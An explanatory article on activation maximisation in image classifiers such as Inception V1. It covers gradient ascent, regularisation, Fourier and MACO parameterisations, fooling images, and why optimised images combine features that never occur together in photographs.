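# Images that maximise a neuron's activation, and what they show about ordinary computation

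## Activation maximisation and the dispute over what it shows

Activation maximisation is a method in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks reach their outputs. A researcher chooses one unit in a network, and a computer searches for the input that makes the unit respond most strongly. If the network processes images, the result is a picture, from which researchers try to infer what the unit detects. They disagree about how much these pictures explain, because the pictures differ visibly from the photographs the network was trained on, and a unit may not behave the same way on extreme inputs as on ordinary ones.

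### Units, channels and features

Much of the evidence comes from a single network, Inception V1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues built it for a competition in classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* (2014). It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns a score for each of 1,000 classes, such as "Siberian husky". It has 22 layers with learned weights between the image and the scores. A layer is one stage of the calculation, which computes new numbers from those the previous stage produced.

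Most of these layers are convolutional. A filter, a small block of weights, moves across the image or the previous layer's output. At each position it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds up the products, and the network then replaces any negative result with zero. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel. The layer called mixed4e has 832 channels, each with 14 by 14 positions, so it produces 163,072 numbers for a single photograph.

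A unit, or neuron, is an element of the network that outputs a single number, called its activation. In convolutional networks, people often use either word for a whole channel. A channel applies the same filter at all 196 positions, so it responds to one pattern wherever it appears, and averaging over the positions gives one number for the channel. The final layer has one unit for each class. Each of these units outputs a logit, the raw score for its class before a last step converts the thousand scores into probabilities that sum to one.

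"Feature" is harder to define, but it roughly means a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, fur or a wheel. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would count "cat plus car" as a feature, when it seems to be a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". The second, properties that people understand, is too narrow because a network may pick up some structure that nobody has recognised yet. Elhage and colleagues tentatively chose the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, though they admitted that this is slightly circular.

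Some units in Inception V1 match a single feature. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of units in an early layer that respond to curved lines with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit covering one orientation. Other units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neuroscientists usually call this "mixed selectivity". A unit that responds to dogs' heads facing both left and right is not polysemantic, because the inputs look different but have an obvious common subject.

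Superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, is one explanation for polysemantic units. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of units. There are too many directions for all of them to be perpendicular, so some overlap, and the presence of one feature registers faintly as the presence of others. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this effect in small networks trained on artificial data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out another possible explanation in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features can have perpendicular directions that lie at an angle to the units, and each unit will then respond to both.

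### The input that excites a unit most

In symbols, activation maximisation looks for

x* = arg max a(x)

where x is an image and a(x) is the activation of the chosen unit when the network receives that image. "Arg max" means the input at which the function is highest, as opposed to the height it reaches there. The network's weights stay fixed throughout, and only the image changes. For Inception V1 an image is a list of 150,528 numbers, three colour values for each pixel, and nothing in the formula requires that a camera could ever have recorded them. No computer can try every combination. In practice the search starts from random noise and improves the image step by step, usually under constraints that keep the result readable. People often call this constrained version feature visualisation.

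Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, who gave the method its name, included a further condition, ‖x‖ = ρ, which fixes the overall magnitude of the input. A unit in the first layer shows why this matters. Before any nonlinear step its response is a weighted sum, w·x. Doubling every value in x doubles that sum, so without a limit there is no strongest input at all. Once the magnitude is fixed, the best input is the one that points the same way as the weights:

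x* = ρw / ‖w‖

For a first-layer unit, the method returns a picture of the filter. No formula gives the maximising image for a deeper unit, because the signal passes through many nonlinear steps before reaching it. The computer has to search for the image, and it may stop at a local peak even if there is a higher one elsewhere.

The obvious alternative is to run a large set of photographs through the network and keep those that excite the unit most, called its top-activating examples. Researchers commonly inspect the top nine. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, identified several weaknesses in this method. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the photograph does not show whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. The dataset may not contain the most informative image. The top nine photographs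 may also all show the same facet, meaning one of several different-looking kinds of input that excite the unit. Erhan and colleagues had already complained that nobody knows how many examples to keep or how to combine them into one description.

Photographs from a dataset have advantages over optimised images. They are the kind of input the network is meant to process, and they include images that excite a unit moderately or barely as well as those that excite it most, whereas optimisation normally produces only one extreme.

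An image that strongly activates a neuron need not contain anything a person would recognise as the corresponding object. If the search for such an image starts from a photograph instead of noise, it can produce an adversarial example, an input that the network misjudges after a change so slight that people may not notice it. Nguyen and colleagues recount a well-known case in which a network labelled a barely changed picture of a school bus "ostrich".

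### Origins

The idea came from neuroscience. In the 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from cells in its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for edges at a particular orientation. Neuroscientists call such images the cell's preferred stimuli. Hubel and Wiesel had to choose their test images by hand, but Erhan and colleagues used an optimiser to find them. They worked with small networks trained on handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. According to *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Le and colleagues later used the technique to visualise whole classes. It reached the public when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, published pictures from Google's networks. Some pictures started as noise and were altered until they showed objects such as bananas. Others started as ordinary photographs,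 in which the program strengthened whatever a chosen layer had detected, so that a cloud that looked slightly like a bird became a detailed bird. The program became famous as DeepDream. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) compared the available techniques, released their code and published a picture for every channel of GoogLeNet, which made the technique a standard tool of interpretability.

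### Causes of firing, or inputs from nowhere

The argument for activation maximisation is that it separates what causes a unit to fire from what merely tends to accompany those causes, which a collection of photographs cannot do. If a unit responds to birds, for example, the photographs that excite it may also contain branches. An optimised picture starts from noise, and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "everything in the resulting image was added to cause the neuron to fire more".

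The dumbbells in *Inceptionism* are a good test of the argument. When Mordvintsev and colleagues searched for images of the class "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network had perhaps never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Top-activating photographs could not have shown whether arms affect the score, since arms would have appeared in them either way. The optimised picture is evidence that they do. Arms can be a cause of the unit's activation even if the network has only learned an accident of its training photographs.

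However, the claim that everything in the picture was put there to excite the unit holds strictly only for unconstrained searches, which mostly yield noise. *Feature Visualization* describes these images as "cheating" by exciting units in ways "that don't occur in real life". Adding constraints makes the pictures easier to read, but some of what appears in them may then be there because of the constraint. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, who advocate the method, concede that when the constraint is a learned model of what real images look like, the strongest kind, it may be unclear which parts of the picture came from the network under study.

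Critics object that these images are unlike the inputs a network ordinarily receives. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) make the most systematic case in *Don't trust your eyes*. They argue that if an image made for a "cat" unit is to explain how the network recognises cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They tested this in Inception V1 and concluded that for most of the network it does not. They also object on mathematical grounds that knowing where a function peaks reveals little about its values elsewhere, unless one already knows a good deal about the function.

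Geirhos and colleagues quote an earlier criticism by Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos, who warned in 2020 that visualisations encourage people to assume that the picture represents the unit's behaviour, that the unit has a clearly bounded function, and that the unit's behaviour represents the network's. Even a perfectly faithful picture would support only the first assumption. The other two could still be false, and someone who looked only at photographs could make the same mistakes.

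Both sides qualify their claims. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Erhan and colleagues, who were cautious from the start, found that their search no longer settled on a single answer for patches of 20 by 20 pixels, and thought it perhaps unrealistic to expect a simple picture of a higher unit once images grew larger. Geirhos and colleagues call the pictures useful for exploration but object to their use as confirmation. They recommend always combining them with other methods, including dataset photographs, and credit Olah's group with the same advice. The remaining dispute is whether a very strong response to an artificial picture is good evidence about the weaker responses that photographs produce.

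### What can excite a unit, what does, and what for

Part of the disagreement comes from running together three questions about a unit:

- What *can* excite it?
- What *does* excite it on ordinary inputs?
- What does the network *use* it for?

Activation maximisation shows only what can excite a unit, and it gives an example rather than a complete list. Top-activating photographs, together with photographs that excite the unit less, show what does excite it on ordinary inputs. To learn how the network uses the unit, researchers can examine the weights that connect it to later layers and how the output changes when they alter its activation.

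For the curve units in Inception V1, the different kinds of evidence agree. Olah and colleagues found that optimisation reliably produces curves, that the ImageNet photographs with the highest activations contain curves at the expected angle, and that those with moderate activations contain less perfect or slightly rotated curves. Units in the next layer use the curve units to detect circles, spirals and curved surfaces. The group also tested the units on curves they had drawn themselves, and built a replacement with hand-set weights that largely reproduced the originals' behaviour. The optimised images are only one of their seven arguments, which together make a far stronger case than an image could alone. Even so, they did not rule out that some rare other stimulus might excite the units.

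The answers can also differ. Geirhos and colleagues deliberately altered a network so that the picture for one unit shows a doughnut, while on photographs the unit responds to feathers. This proves that what can excite a unit may have nothing in common with what does excite it, but not how often the two differ in networks that nobody has tampered with. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert describe optimisation as showing "what a model is really looking for". Such phrases hide the difference because they sound like an answer to all three questions at once. The picture plainly does excite its unit, and the critics' comparison with photographs does not show otherwise.

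Whether the network uses a feature is the hardest of the three to establish. Unit 55 of mixed4e fires for cats and for cars, as both its optimised pictures and its photographs show. But a later layer combines the unit's output with that of hundreds of others, and from the combination it might recover the cat, the car or neither. Shi and colleagues point out that a description in words may predict very well when a feature is active even if the network doesn't use that feature. Showing that the network does use it requires changing the feature and measuring the effect on the network's behaviour.

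## Making the image by gradient ascent under constraints

How much a synthetic image reveals about a unit depends partly on how the computer searched for it. The search relies on the gradient calculation used to train neural networks. Most research on the method has been about ways to restrict the search, and every restriction affects the resulting image.

### Following the gradient

The basic algorithm is short. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, set it out in much the same way as this:

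1. Fill an image with random pixel values.
2. Run the network on the image and record the chosen unit's activation.
3. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient, a list of numbers that gives, for every colour value in the image, how fast the activation would rise if that value alone increased slightly.
4. Change every colour value a little in the direction that raises the activation, then return to step 2.

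In symbols, the change in step 4 is

x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

where ∂a/∂x is the gradient and η is the step size, which the researcher picks by trial. One backward pass through the network delivers the whole gradient. Training uses the same backward pass, called backpropagation, to find out how each weight should change. The loop ends when the activation reaches a chosen level or after a fixed number of steps.

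For a first-layer unit, the gradient before any nonlinearity is the filter's weights, so each step adds a little more of the filter to the image. For a deeper unit, the gradient is accurate only near the current image, so the computer must recalculate it at each step.

The search can start from an image other than pure noise. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, it began with a blank image, and the average training photograph was added to the result. The starting image seems to affect the layout of the final image more than its subject. According to *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), repeated runs with the same objective put landmarks such as eyes in different places. According to the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, runs from different random images often converge on similar results.

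### What to maximise

The quantity that the search raises is its objective. *Feature Visualization* lists five common ones:

| Objective | Quantity that the search raises |
|---|---|
| Single position | One channel's activation at one place in the image |
| Channel | One channel's activation over all places |
| Whole layer | The squared activations of every unit in a layer |
| Logit | The raw score for one class |
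| Class probability | The score for one class after conversion into a probability |

A unit at a single position receives input from only part of the image, its receptive field, and the gradient is zero everywhere else. The channel objective affects the whole image, because every pixel is near the centre of some position's receptive field. As *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains, the image then fills with copies of whatever the channel responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of their pictures this way, so repeated eyes in one of them are not evidence that the channel needs more than one eye.

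DeepDream uses the whole-layer objective. The gradient of a squared activation a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the units that already respond most have the most influence on the next step. The program therefore exaggerates whatever a layer has already detected in a photograph.

For a class, the researcher can maximise either the logit or the probability. A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities. If z_k is the logit for class k, its probability is

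p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_k) + the sum of exp(z_j) over all other classes j)

The softmax probability of a class can rise because its own logit rises or because the other logits fall. Suppose all 1,000 logits are 0, which gives each class a probability of 0.1%. Raising the logit for "bee" to 10 lifts its probability to 95.7%. Leaving "bee" at 0 and lowering the other 999 logits to −10 also gives 95.7%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In the second case, the image contains no more evidence of a bee than it did at the start.

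*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* gave this as the reason for maximising the logit, and reported that maximising the probability produced poorer pictures. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better pictures from logits, but they mention that the reason might instead be that softmax makes the search harder. They tried an equivalent formula that is usually easier to optimise and found it no better, which is some evidence against that explanation.

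Nguyen and colleagues point out in their survey that an image that maximises the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to excite the "impala" unit as well, sometimes more strongly. They recommend maximising the probability to find out what distinguishes a class from similar classes. The logit is better for finding out what counts as evidence for the class, including evidence that it shares with others.

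### Why the unconstrained search ends in noise

With any of these objectives, an unrestricted search usually produces fine, speckled, unrecognisable patterns. They have high spatial frequency, meaning that brightness or colour changes sharply from one pixel to the next. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so most of the variation has low frequency. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that adjusting the step size did not fix the problem. After a long enough search, some of what the unit detects tends to appear too, but the noise dominates.

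Part of the cause is how networks shrink images. Many convolutional layers have a stride of two, so the filter moves two pixels at a time. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how this affects the gradient. In a single row of pixels, a filter three pixels wide covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. It covers pixels 3 and 5 twice, but pixels 2, 4 and 6 only once. On the backward pass, each filter position sends its share of the gradient to the pixels beneath it, so pixels 3 and 5 receive twice as many contributions as their neighbours. In two dimensions the ratio rises to four to one and the pattern becomes a checkerboard. Some pixels then change much faster than others for reasons unrelated to the picture's content.

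Max pooling also shrinks its input, by keeping only the largest number in each small block, often two by two. On the backward pass, that number receives the block's entire gradient and the others receive none. Odena and colleagues suspected that this causes the less regular speckle that appears alongside the checkerboards.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues later measured the effect in ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, in *Saliency Strikes Back* (2023). They were studying attribution maps, which mark the pixels that mattered to a decision and often rely on the same gradient. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling operation. This also happened in an untrained copy of the network, so it cannot depend on learning. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly over each block, the high frequencies fell.

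The gradient can be used to predict how the network's output changes when the image changes slightly, and in tests the prediction was almost as good after the gradient's high frequencies were deleted. Much of the gradient's fine pattern therefore carries little information about the output. It still matters for activation maximisation, because it builds up over the hundreds or thousands of steps that a search takes along the gradient.

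Strides and pooling explain only part of the noise, and Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert say they do not fully understand it. An uneven gradient explains why the search adds speckle, but not why the speckle excites the unit so strongly. That sensitivity seems closely related to adversarial examples.

### Unrecognisable images and confident labels

The best-known demonstration of this sensitivity comes from Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014). In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, they tried to produce recognisable images for each class and failed. They worked with AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, and a smaller network that classifies handwritten digits. Their main method was artificial evolution, which needs no gradient. The program changed images at random and kept a changed version whenever the network gave it a higher probability for some class.

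For digits, evolution took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that the network assigned to a digit with 99.99% probability, and they looked nothing like digits. ImageNet was harder. When the program altered pixels independently, the median probability after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, although 45 classes reached at least 99%. A second version built images from a formula that favours symmetry and repetition, and its median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7% for photographs that AlexNet classified correctly. People could not have named the objects in these images unprompted, but many of the images contained a detail typical of the class, such as red stitching on white for "baseball".

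Nguyen and colleagues then tried gradient ascent and reached 99.99% with images that were again mostly unrecognisable. All these figures are probabilities, so they show that the intended class was far ahead of its rivals, but not that its logit was unusually high. The group attributed the unrecognisable images to the classifier learning only the boundaries between classes. Every possible image falls on one side or another, so the region classified as "baseball" may be far larger than the part occupied by photographs of baseballs, and an unrestricted search can end anywhere in that region.

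The group added the fooling images to the training set as a separate class, retrained the network, and evolved new images against it. For ImageNet, the median probability of the target class fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The digit network was still as easy to fool after 15 rounds of retraining.

### Penalties on fine detail

The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the objective:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

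R(x) measures an undesirable property of the image, and λ sets how heavily it counts. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* used the sum of the squared pixel values as R(x), a softer constraint than the fixed magnitude that Erhan and colleagues had imposed. This penalty prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the image, but it also discourages strong contrast where the unit responds to it.

Total variation is a penalty on noise that adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is large for speckle and small for smooth areas. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) introduced it to this field in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*. They raised the differences to an adjustable power β, which changes how the penalty affects edges. Suppose brightness rises from 0 to 1. If it rises between two adjacent pixels, the penalty is 1 for any β. If it rises in ten steps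 of 0.1, the penalty is 1 when β is 1, but 0.1 when β is 2. Setting β to 2 removes spikes more effectively, but penalises the sharp edge ten times as much as the gradual one. Mahendran and Vedaldi accepted some loss of sharpness in return for fewer artefacts.

Blurring the image slightly after every step has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. In the notation of the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, the update becomes

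x ← r(x) + η ∂a/∂x

where r is the blurring operation. *Feature Visualization* explains that this amounts to a penalty on each frequency in the image, with higher frequencies paying more. Fur, hair and the outlines of objects also consist of high frequencies, so blurring weakens them along with the noise. A bilateral filter does less damage because it blurs within regions and preserves the edges between them.

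A supplement to the 2014 paper by Nguyen and colleagues reports that these penalties lowered the network's confidence. With a penalty on pixel values alone, the average probability across the classes shown was 98.6%, compared with 99.99% for the unrestricted search. With stronger blurring, many classes never reached 99%, though some of their pictures were clearer.

### Random shifts and rotations

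Another approach leaves fine detail alone and removes whatever depends on exact alignment. Before each step the program shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random, so the search looks for an image that excites the unit on average over many such changes:

x* = arg max E[a(τ(x))]

Here τ is a random transformation and E is the average over all of them. A checkerboard that matches the network's strides may lose its effect when the image moves by one pixel, whereas a picture of an eye keeps nearly all of its effect. Odena and colleagues compared DeepDream images made at a fixed position with ones made at a different position each step, and found far weaker checkerboards in the second set. The shifts change which pixels receive excess gradient, so the excess partly cancels.

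*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) also gives a more general mathematical reason. It proves that taking a gradient amplifies the parts of a network's response that fluctuate fastest as the input changes, and that averaging over random perturbations suppresses those parts. The theorems are about attribution maps, but gradient ascent with random transformations combines the same two operations.

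According to *Feature Visualization*, even small transformations are very effective, especially when combined with some control on high frequencies. They also have a drawback, though it is harder to see than the softening of edges. If a unit responds only to lines within two degrees of vertical, maximising its average activation over rotations of up to five degrees in either direction favours other features that activate it more consistently across those rotations. An image made this way is therefore likely to understate how precisely a unit is tuned.

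### Fourier coordinates and the 2017 recipe

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves with different frequencies and orientations. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had the search adjust the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. The image is then

x = F⁻¹(w·z)

where z holds the numbers that the search adjusts, w is a fixed scale for each frequency, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. They chose w to match the statistics of photographs, so it is large for low frequencies and small for high ones.

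The scaling makes fine detail slow to develop. Suppose a wave's strength in the image is w·z, and the activation rises at a rate g as this strength increases. The activation then rises at a rate wg as z increases, so a gradient step changes z by ηwg and the wave's strength by ηw²g. For the same g, a wave with w = 0.1 grows a hundred times more slowly than one with w = 1.

Colours need similar treatment. In photographs, the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together. Olah's group measured this correlation in the training set and replaced the three values with combinations of them that vary independently.

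Their full recipe runs for 2,560 steps in these coordinates. It uses Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size separately for each number it adjusts, at a learning rate of 0.05. Adam partly evens out the differences in speed, so a wave with a w of 0.1 grows roughly ten times more slowly instead of a hundred. At every step the program transforms the image in this order:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
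2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Unlike a penalty, the change of coordinates leaves the objective the same. Every image is still possible and has the same activation as before, but the direction of steepest ascent changes, so the search takes a different route and, where there are many local peaks, may reach a different one. Fine detail can still form if the gradient consistently points towards it. With a penalty, a different image may have the highest total, and a feature will never appear if it adds more to the penalty than to the activation.

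In practice the distinction is less clear, because the search stops long before it reaches a peak. Olah's group could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead it to different peaks. The images kept improving as the group multiplied the number of steps, which suggests that ordinary gradient ascent is just slow. But the coordinates seemed to reduce high frequencies even without any other constraint.

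*Feature Accentuation* (2024) compares searches that start from a photograph and run on Inception V1. The search altered the photograph in visible and meaningful ways when it adjusted Fourier coordinates, but not when it adjusted pixels directly.

The scaling matters more than the Fourier transform itself, because without scaling the transform only rotates the space of images. The steepest direction rotates with it, so plain gradient ascent produces the same pictures as before. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, applied the method to four newer networks and credited the Fourier form itself with suppressing noise. But their published procedure uses plain gradient ascent without scaling. If their program follows it, the random transformations must be responsible for the improvement.

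### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

The 2017 recipe works less well on newer and deeper networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to make images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer, a kind of network that divides an image into patches and passes information between all of them. On average, the images had much more energy at high frequencies than photographs do. The group did not see this excess in older convolutional networks. They suggested that in very deep networks the scaling no longer suppresses fine detail, which eventually dominates the image.

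Their alternative, MACO, makes the excess impossible. Each number in an image's Fourier transform is complex, so it has a magnitude r and a phase φ:

z = r·exp(iφ)

The magnitude is the strength of the wave, and the phase determines where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a large collection of photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

φ* = arg max E[a(τ(F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ))))], where r is the average of |F(x)| over photographs x

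The finished image is F⁻¹(r·exp(iφ*)). The group justifies optimising only the phase by arguing that people recognise objects mainly from it. An edge appears where the crests of many waves line up, so the search can create outlines by shifting waves without strengthening them. Fixing every wave's magnitude also fixes the overall magnitude of the image, so the search needs no separate limit on it. There is no penalty weight to tune, and MACO needs only two random transformations, adding noise and cropping the image to a quarter of its size on average. The search takes 256 steps.

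Unlike the scaling in the 2017 recipe, MACO's constraint excludes most images, however long the search runs. This removes noise but can also hide a unit's real preference. For example, a unit that responds to fine netting may need more energy at one high frequency than the average photograph contains, which MACO cannot supply. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need a spectrum unlike that of natural images, for instance to reveal that a network relies on an irrelevant feature.

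The table compares MACO with the Fourier method and with a search that adjusts pixels directly, using 500 images per method on three networks. FlexiViT and ViT are vision transformers, and ResNetV2 is convolutional. The plausibility score measures how far the network's internal activity for an image is from its activity for photographs of the same class, so lower is better. The transfer score is the percentage of images that another network assigns to the intended class, given as a range over six other networks.

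| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1473 | 1097 | 1248 |
| | Fourier | 1815 | 1817 | 1837 |
| | Pixels | 1866 | 1920 | 1933 |
| Transfer (higher is better) | MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
| | Fourier | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

MACO scored better on both measures for every network, and it also helped people predict the networks' responses. Some of its advantage in plausibility is unsurprising, since it starts with information about photographs that the search would otherwise have to find. The transfer scores are more persuasive, because an image that several other networks assign to the intended class probably contains features of that class and not just patterns peculiar to one network. MACO's advantage was small on a third measure, FID, which compares a whole set of images with a set of photographs. On ResNetV2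 it scored 312.66 against 318.15, where lower is better.

A later comparison was less favourable to MACO. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) ran each image back through the network that had produced it and checked whether the network assigned it to the intended class. ResNet50 did so for only 29% of MACO's images and 21% of the Fourier method's. For DenseNet121, another convolutional network, the figures were 9% for MACO and 16% for the Fourier method. An image made to maximise one class's logit can still be assigned to another class, because raising one logit does nothing to hold down the others, as the hartebeest and the impala illustrate. Görgün and colleagues found that the images contain irrelevant features which favour other classes. They were testing their own competing method, and their networks and settings differed from those of Fel's group. Still, the gap between the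 two sets of results suggests that MACO's success depends heavily on the network and the settings.

### Higher activation or greater realism

Fel and colleagues also removed the components of each method to find out what they contributed. This is the clearest measurement of what the constraints cost. The experiment used FlexiViT, and its plausibility scores are on a different scale from those above, so they are comparable only with each other:

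| Version | Logit | Plausibility (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 5.12 | 571.68 |
| MACO without its transparency mask | 5.05 | 617.9 |
| MACO without mask or random crops | 8.18 | 680.1 |
| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 11.7 | 707.3 |
| Fourier, complete | 3.22 | 673.3 |
| Fourier without random transformations | 12.4 | 735.9 |

The mask hides parts of the finished picture that mattered little during the search, and it barely affects the logit. Removing the random transformations raises the logit from 3.22 to 12.4 for the Fourier method and from about 5 to 11.7 for MACO, but makes the images less plausible.

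Within each method, images with higher activation are less realistic, and those with the highest activation are unreadable. The complete Fourier recipe reaches only about a quarter of the logit that the same search achieves without transformations. Its readable picture is therefore far from the input that activates the unit most, although people often describe such pictures that way.

A well-chosen constraint can reduce the trade-off between activation and realism. With all its components in place, MACO has both a higher logit and a better plausibility score than the complete Fourier method. But neither method produced an image that combined its highest logit with its best plausibility, and the researcher sets the balance between the two by choosing the size of the crops or the strength of the noise.

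## Why the strongest image mixes features that never occur together

Once constraints have removed most of the noise, the images contain recognisable things, but in arrangements that don't appear in real photographs. A cat's eyes merge with the front of a car, or pieces of pepper cover the picture without forming a whole pepper. Much of this incoherence comes from how a unit combines inputs from the previous layer.

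### Adding up evidence

As Olah and colleagues describe it, every unit in Inception V1 computes a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer and then applies ReLU, the step that replaces negative results with zero:

a(x) = max(0, w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + b)

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the activations of earlier units, each w is a weight, and b is a constant that the network learns along with the weights. An earlier unit excites this one if its weight is positive and inhibits it if its weight is negative. As long as the total is above zero, the gradient is a sum too:

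∂a/∂x = w₁ ∂f₁/∂x + w₂ ∂f₂/∂x + …

Each step of the search therefore pushes towards every feature with a positive weight at once. No term depends on whether two features could appear in the same scene. If cats' eyes and car headlights both have positive weights, a headlight raises the activation just as much in a picture of a cat as in a picture of a car.

Suppose a unit adds up four features, each with a weight of 1. An image has limited space and contrast, so the search cannot strengthen the features indefinitely. Suppose the squares of their strengths must total 1. One feature alone can then have a strength of 1, which gives an activation of 1. All four at a strength of 0.5 meet the same limit, since 4 × 0.5² = 1, but give an activation of 2. With n features at equal strength, the activation is √n, so the advantage of mixing grows with the number of features. If the weights differ, the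 best mixture gives each feature a strength proportional to its weight, so a feature with a small positive weight still appears faintly.

Mixing features raises the activation only under some constraints. If the strengths themselves must total 1, four features at 0.25 each give an activation of 1, the same as one feature alone. If one weight is even slightly larger than the others, the best image contains only that feature.

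When the squares of the feature strengths must total 1, a feature at half strength uses only a quarter of that total, so raising it from half to full strength uses three times as much as raising it from zero to half. Strengthening a single feature also brings diminishing returns when a unit's response saturates. Once the image contains one clear eye, strengthening that eye barely raises the activation of an eye detector, and adding an ear helps the search more. Saturation therefore favours mixtures. Thresholds favour concentrating on one feature, because if a feature has no effect until it reaches a certain strength, four faint features may achieve nothing where one strong feature would succeed.

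A simple sum may not describe a real network well, because real networks have many layers. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, tested this on several image classifiers, using 20 random class units and a large set of ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they multiplied every activation in an earlier layer by the gradient of the class's logit with respect to that activation, then added up the products. For most layers, this total correlated almost perfectly with the logit, but the correlation was drastically lower when they used pixels instead of a hidden layer. This suggests that a simple sum describes how hidden features combine fairly well, though it doesn't work for pixels. The gradients also change from one image to the next as units switch on and off, so one feature can still alter the effect of another.

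### Inhibition between features

One feature can reduce another's contribution through negative weights. To see what this does to the example, suppose that each of the four features weakens each of the others by a fraction k of its own strength. If the image contains n features at equal strength, and the squares of their strengths still total 1, the activation is √n × (1 − (n − 1)k):

| Inhibition (k) | One feature | Two features | Three features | Four features |
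|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.04 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.20 |

With k at 0.2 the best image contains two features, and with k at 0.3 it contains only one.

In Inception V1, the pathways that detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other in this way. Olah and colleagues traced these mirrored pathways through three layers, to later units that combine them and respond to heads facing either way. Yet they describe the geometry in the optimised image for a dog-head unit as "not possible". One likely reason is that signals for eyes, fur and snouts also reach the later units through more direct connections, which bypass the two pathways and their mutual inhibition.

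A weighted sum can also capture some of an image's layout, because a filter has separate weights for each position. Olah and colleagues found a car detector in layer mixed4c that responds to windows at the top of its filter and wheels at the bottom. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues add that the same features in the opposite positions inhibit the detector (*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, 2026). An image that maximises this unit's activation should therefore have wheels below windows.

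The separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads seem to be more than the task requires, because a photograph's label is the same whichever way the dog faces. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised to find them, since the network could have detected just a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Training puts even less pressure on the network to rule out combinations that never occur, because it adjusts the weights only according to the network's results on the training photographs. Those photographs almost never contain a cat's face fused with a radiator grille, so probably nothing stops the search from using this combination.

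### Repeated motifs

The channel objective adds a second sum on top of the first. For a channel in mixed4e, the search maximises the average over its 196 positions:

A(x) = (a₁(x) + a₂(x) + … + a₁₉₆(x)) / 196

A motif that raises the activation at one position by 19.6 raises the average by 0.1. A second copy elsewhere adds another 0.1, so the image fills with copies. If a cat's face and a car's front excite the channel equally, one of each raises the average as much as two cats or two cars, and the random starting image may determine which of them develops in each region. An image of cats beside cars is therefore not evidence that the channel responds to the two together at any one position.

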